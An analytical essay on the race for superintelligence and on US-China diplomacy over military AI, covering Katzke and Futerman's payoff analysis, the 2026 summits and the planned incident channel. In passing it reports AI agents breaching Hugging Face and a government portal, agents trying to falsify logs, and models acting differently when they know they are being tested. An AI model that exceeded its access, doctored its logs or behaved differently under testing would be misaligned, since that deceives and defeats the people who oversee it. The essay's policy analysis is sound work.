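In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level abilities. Some advocates of racing go further and want the United States to build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman use these advocates' own assumptions to argue that this idea is a trap.

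The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, the leading state creates three dangers for itself.

The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The leading state could avoid this if the rival didn't foresee the loss, but then there would be little reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but would have to hide enormous data centres. The rival might also not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for precautions. Security that stops the rival from stealing the technology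 gives it more reason to attack.

The winner could also lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to defeat every army would threaten its owner too if it escaped control, though they don't estimate how likely it is to escape. Such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

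Military AI could destroy the political order it was supposed to defend, even if it stayed under control. A company or a few officials who commanded it might be able to overpower the rest of the state, so an American victory could end democracy in the United States.

The argument depends heavily on its first assumption. If AI improves gradually and spreads quickly, rivals can keep up and no country gains a decisive advantage. Countries would then have less reason to attack one another, and Katzke and Futerman's case would not apply. Katzke and Futerman accept this because they aim to show that the argument for racing undermines itself. A government that wants faster progress for ordinary economic or military reasons can accept their logic and still pursue that progress.

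It is also uncertain whether a rival would launch a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman cite war games in which countries that fell behind often turned to military action, but the players faced no real consequences. An actual government would have to weigh the threat of a rival's superintelligence against the immediate risk of nuclear retaliation.

The danger to democracy means little to an autocrat, who may welcome a system that strengthens his hold on the country. He would still have reason to fear the official or general in charge of it, but he might continue to build it and divide control, as Soviet leaders did with nuclear warheads.

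Katzke and Futerman illustrate their conclusion with a game. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even weak monitoring might provide that much confidence.

The result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. This value implies that a state would be much worse off winning the race alone than if nobody had raced. Officials who expect to control the system would choose a higher number. If racing alone is worth T, restraint is the better choice only when the rival's chance of holding back is above 1/(11 − T).

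| Value of racing alone (T) | Chance that the rival holds back needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| Above 10 | No chance is high enough |

Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believes it can control superintelligence will race even if it is certain its rival won't.

Recent incidents offer some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, though the independent investigators did not set out to check this. An optimistic official could conclude that the problem was a failure to switch on known protections. But OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, and a state in a race would need to run similar tests on much more capable systems.

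A government that doubts it can keep control of its own AI can still have reason to race if it fears a rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. Because the American government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it accepts the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. Katzke and Futerman recommend a verified agreement to address this problem.

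The government would instead wait if it feared Chinese dominance less, for example if it considered dominance 40% as bad as losing control and thought China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The risk from waiting would then be equivalent to a 9.2% chance of losing control, slightly below the 10% risk from going ahead. In the original example, stronger evidence of self-inflicted harm could have the same effect, but only if it convinced the government that its own chance of losing control was above 20%. An increase from 10% to 15% would make the project 50% more dangerous without giving the government a reason to stop alone.

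## What governments have done with the evidence on military AI

About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use at the first international summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed a second text in Seoul the next year, but China did not. At the third summit, in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

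The La Coruña text was not legally binding. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Most of these would protect the army that followed them, because a poorly tested weapon may hit the side using it. The Pentagon already had a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons that called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A state can follow a rule at home without wanting others to hold it to that rule, so the missing signatures don't show that the two armies reject the precautions. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not.

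### The talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human approval. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including the ban on fragments that X-rays can't detect.

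The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to reach a binding agreement by the end of the year. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that early on 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections over procedure had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

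The conference works by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a proposal. The result therefore shows what the least willing governments would accept, which may be far from what most governments have concluded from the evidence. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference began. Governments couldn't settle whether those elements should bind them.

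Khaama Press doesn't name China among the opponents. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, strikes indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban would barely restrict China. Sceptics would say that China is offering to give up only weapons it doesn't need. But a weapon that nobody can stop also endangers its owner, so the offer is equally consistent with the view that states restrain themselves to avoid self-inflicted harm.

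Most of the arguments in Geneva are about harm to civilians and who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. The UN human rights office also made an argument closer to self-interest, warning that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. Meselson made much the same argument against germ weapons, but in 1969 the United States could rely on its nuclear arsenal instead. The United States has no such substitute for autonomous weapons and is expanding its use of them.

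### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already had a strong reason to avoid a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever the other did. Governments can still be tempted to automate, however. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, although it kept officers in the process. The 2024 statement may have somewhat reassured each government about the other, but it probably didn't change either one's plans.

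Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no regular series of meetings followed. The present talks are closely tied to trade diplomacy. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 provided for new intergovernmental bodies on trade and investment, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the later agreement. In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The discussion was led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, neither of whom commands any armed forces.

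A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the next round would be in November (*Urgent*, 2026). The American announcement said it would be by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

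It isn't yet clear whether that round took place. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but at a separate leaders' meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, still described the dialogue as due that month.

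The most ambitious step is also the hardest to pin down. On 20 November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

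China's account is more general. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, compared the two accounts and found that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. China might accept the rule but prefer not to publish it, or Bessent might have presented a broad remark as a firmer promise than Xi meant to make.

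| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | The same | How much automation is allowed before that decision |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Whether it should produce any rules |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A direct channel for serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | When it starts, which incidents count and what each side must share |
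| Military decisions, November 2026 | Humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and no autonomous major actions | AI always under human control | What counts as a major action or as human involvement |

Even Bessent's version contains two different rules. One requires a human in every military decision that AI makes, while the weaker one only keeps AI from carrying out major actions by itself. If a commander approves an operation in which 500 drones then choose their own targets, the operation may satisfy the weaker rule, but nobody has approved any of the individual strikes. Centrum.cz also raises the question of whether approving an operation would be enough.

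None of the four steps provides for enforcement or verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen agreement. Verification would be difficult even if both wanted it. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army might be able to switch between them with a software change. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that a deal on human control will be weak without inspections, since spies and satellites can count drones much more easily than they can tell who decides when to fire.

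### What the incidents changed

The incident channel is the best evidence that governments paid attention to the failures of AI agents in 2026. The United States and China agreed on it two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to internet resources in either country. VOA also reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, which suggests that governments' own systems are vulnerable.

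Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue could cover the same danger of autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, says the two countries need to learn immediately when a model escapes or gets out of control.

The timing is consistent with the incidents having influenced the talks, but doesn't prove it. The two governments had already discussed AI risks in 2024. By September 2026 they were trying to improve relations and negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so they had a political reason to announce something on AI. The incidents probably influenced the channel's purpose, but may have had less to do with the decision to create it.

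Neither government slowed its military use of AI in response, as far as their public statements show. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit ended, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, The Epoch Times). In a January memo on AI strategy, Hegseth had told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its operators intend.

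In the memo, Hegseth was unusually open about his judgement on the last of the six links between evidence and policy. He acknowledged that the technology poses a danger to the side using it, but concluded that competition outweighed that danger. He wrote the memo before the July incident, but the new command suggests that the incident didn't change his mind.

China publishes less about its military plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up decisions so they can act faster than their adversaries. This would make it harder to keep humans in control in any useful sense, because an officer with only a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may have no time to check it. Liao worries that commanders will rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions humans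 must make.

American leaders still object to broader limits. At the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". On 16 November, three days before he met Xi, his administration tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, which limit a rival's AI rather than America's own. China opposed the restrictions, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists them among the threats to the improvement in relations.

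Bessent's interview suggests one reason evidence of harm has had so little effect on what the United States does. He described Chinese models as dangerous and blamed them for AI attacks. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and some of the harm fell on the company testing them. Such an incident gives officials a reason for caution if they treat it as a warning about their own technology, but a reason to go faster if they see AI attacks mainly as something a rival does to them.

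The Shenzhen rule also does little about the July failure. Humans at OpenAI were involved throughout the test, but they did not understand what the agents were doing. A rule that a human must launch an operation does not cover an agent that exceeds its orders afterwards.

Governments have therefore changed what they say, as in the statements on human control, more than what they do. The two governments have agreed to create one procedure, the incident channel, and Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. None of the steps so far requires an army to restrain its use of AI, for example by withdrawing a weapon, delaying it until it passes a safety test, or no longer using agents for some kinds of attack. In the American Senate, Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that aim to preserve human judgement in military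 AI, but neither has passed.

An army may still have tightened its control over AI agents without telling anyone, much as Soviet leaders kept warheads apart from the units that would fire them. If so, the evidence could have changed policy. Such a change would make the technology safer to own, but it wouldn't reassure a rival who didn't know about it.

The outcome in Geneva also doesn't prove that American officials ignored the evidence. Bessent announced the Shenzhen agreement less than a day before the conference ended without a mandate for binding rules, which the United States had opposed. A government can believe that humans should stay involved and still refuse to bind itself because it doubts that its rivals would comply. Better evidence of harm wouldn't be enough to change such a government's position unless it also had some way to know what its rivals were doing.

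### What a suspicious rival could still doubt

Much of the public evidence about the failures of AI agents in 2026 comes from American companies and researchers, so Chinese officials may suspect that the United States wants to use it to slow China down. European officials were similarly suspicious of American warnings about CFCs. Several methods can make evidence more convincing to a rival, but none removes all doubt.

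One approach is to have American and Chinese experts examine the dangers together. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The group has compiled a glossary to help the two sides use the same terms. The dialogue resembles what Haas described, since people like Allen and Fu know both the subject and the officials who make decisions.

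Such a group could help produce concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Liao says there are too few of these. If experts from both countries worked through the same scenario, each government could hear about the danger from people it knew, as European ministers heard about acid rain from their own scientists. But those scientists could measure sulphur in rain, while these experts may know nothing about the secret systems that matter most. A Chinese participant who called a Chinese weapon unsafe might also damage his career, so American officials could suspect that he was repeating the official line. Chinese officials could suspect that the American participants were there to gather intelligence.

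International scientific assessments draw on more countries, so they are harder to dismiss as one government's propaganda. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews research on AI risks but concentrates on general-purpose AI rather than weapons. The United Nations has also set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its mandate excludes military uses, and the United States voted against appointing its members. Neither Bengio's team nor the panel can inspect the systems that armies have deployed.

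Even a thorough assessment would depend on results that companies and governments choose to release. A rival could suspect them of leaving out the worst failures or exaggerating a danger to justify restrictions. Tests can also mislead the people who run them, since models may look more peaceful when they know they are being tested, as they did in Chupilkin's experiment.

A government may trust evidence more if it can produce that evidence itself. If researchers publish exactly how they tested an agent, Chinese scientists can run the same test on Chinese agents and see whether those also get around their controls. Officials in Beijing could then check the findings for themselves, much as looking out the window helped residents judge the American embassy's smog readings. They would also learn whether their own systems would endanger them, which is what matters most to them. But if the Chinese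 agents stayed within their controls, officials might decide that only American engineering was at fault. A detailed description of how agents escape could also help someone who wanted to build agents that do.

The planned incident channel would work differently, because each government would report its own failures. Triolo says that both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, expects the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Yuyuan Tantian goes further, calling for deadlines, a list of what each side must share, and consequences for a side that fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notifications,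 nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risk is changing.

A notification would be most valuable when an agent's intrusion looked like a deliberate attack, but a state that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. If a larger share of intrusions were attacks during a crisis, the message would be less believable just when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Suppose that every state reports its accidents and that half the attackers falsely claim to have had one. If 80 of every 100 serious intrusions in calm times are accidents, the victim would receive 90 messages, of which 80, or about 89%, would be true. If only 30 of every 100 are accidents in a crisis, the victim would receive 65 messages, of which 30, or about 46%, would be true.

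The sender could make the message more convincing by adding details that an attacker would want to hide, such as records of what the agent did and instructions for removing it. But these details may reveal how the system works. The records may also be wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly tried to falsify logs, and a government relying on such logs could unknowingly give a false account of its own accident.

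Either side may also fail to use the channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If no message arrives, a rival can't tell whether there was no incident, the other government doesn't know what happened, or it is hiding the incident. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence between them.

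A wary government needs evidence about the danger, but it also wants to know whether its rival is holding back. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes signals that a state could send to show its restraint. A signal works only if a state planning to cheat would be unwilling to send it. A public promise to keep humans in control fails this test because a state gives up almost nothing by making it.

Letting foreign observers see how an army approves strikes would be more convincing. Suppose gaining a rival's trust is worth 5 to a state. An honest state would lose 3 from a visit, in expense and secrecy, while a cheating state would lose 12, because the observers would probably discover the cheating. Only the honest state would invite them. If the observers could also learn how to defeat the system in battle, the honest state might lose 6. Then neither state would invite them, and the rival couldn't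 tell which was honest. Britain faced the same problem with inspectors in the interwar talks.

Observers would also see only what an army did during their visit. A weapon may require human approval while they are there and stop requiring it once they leave, or during a war. Destroying hardware is harder to undo, but much of the hardware behind military AI has civilian uses that neither government wants to give up. A state could send a clearer signal by scrapping a weapon built only for autonomous attack. Its rival would then have to judge, as Soviet officers did after 1969, whether the state had really given something up or was building a replacement elsewhere.
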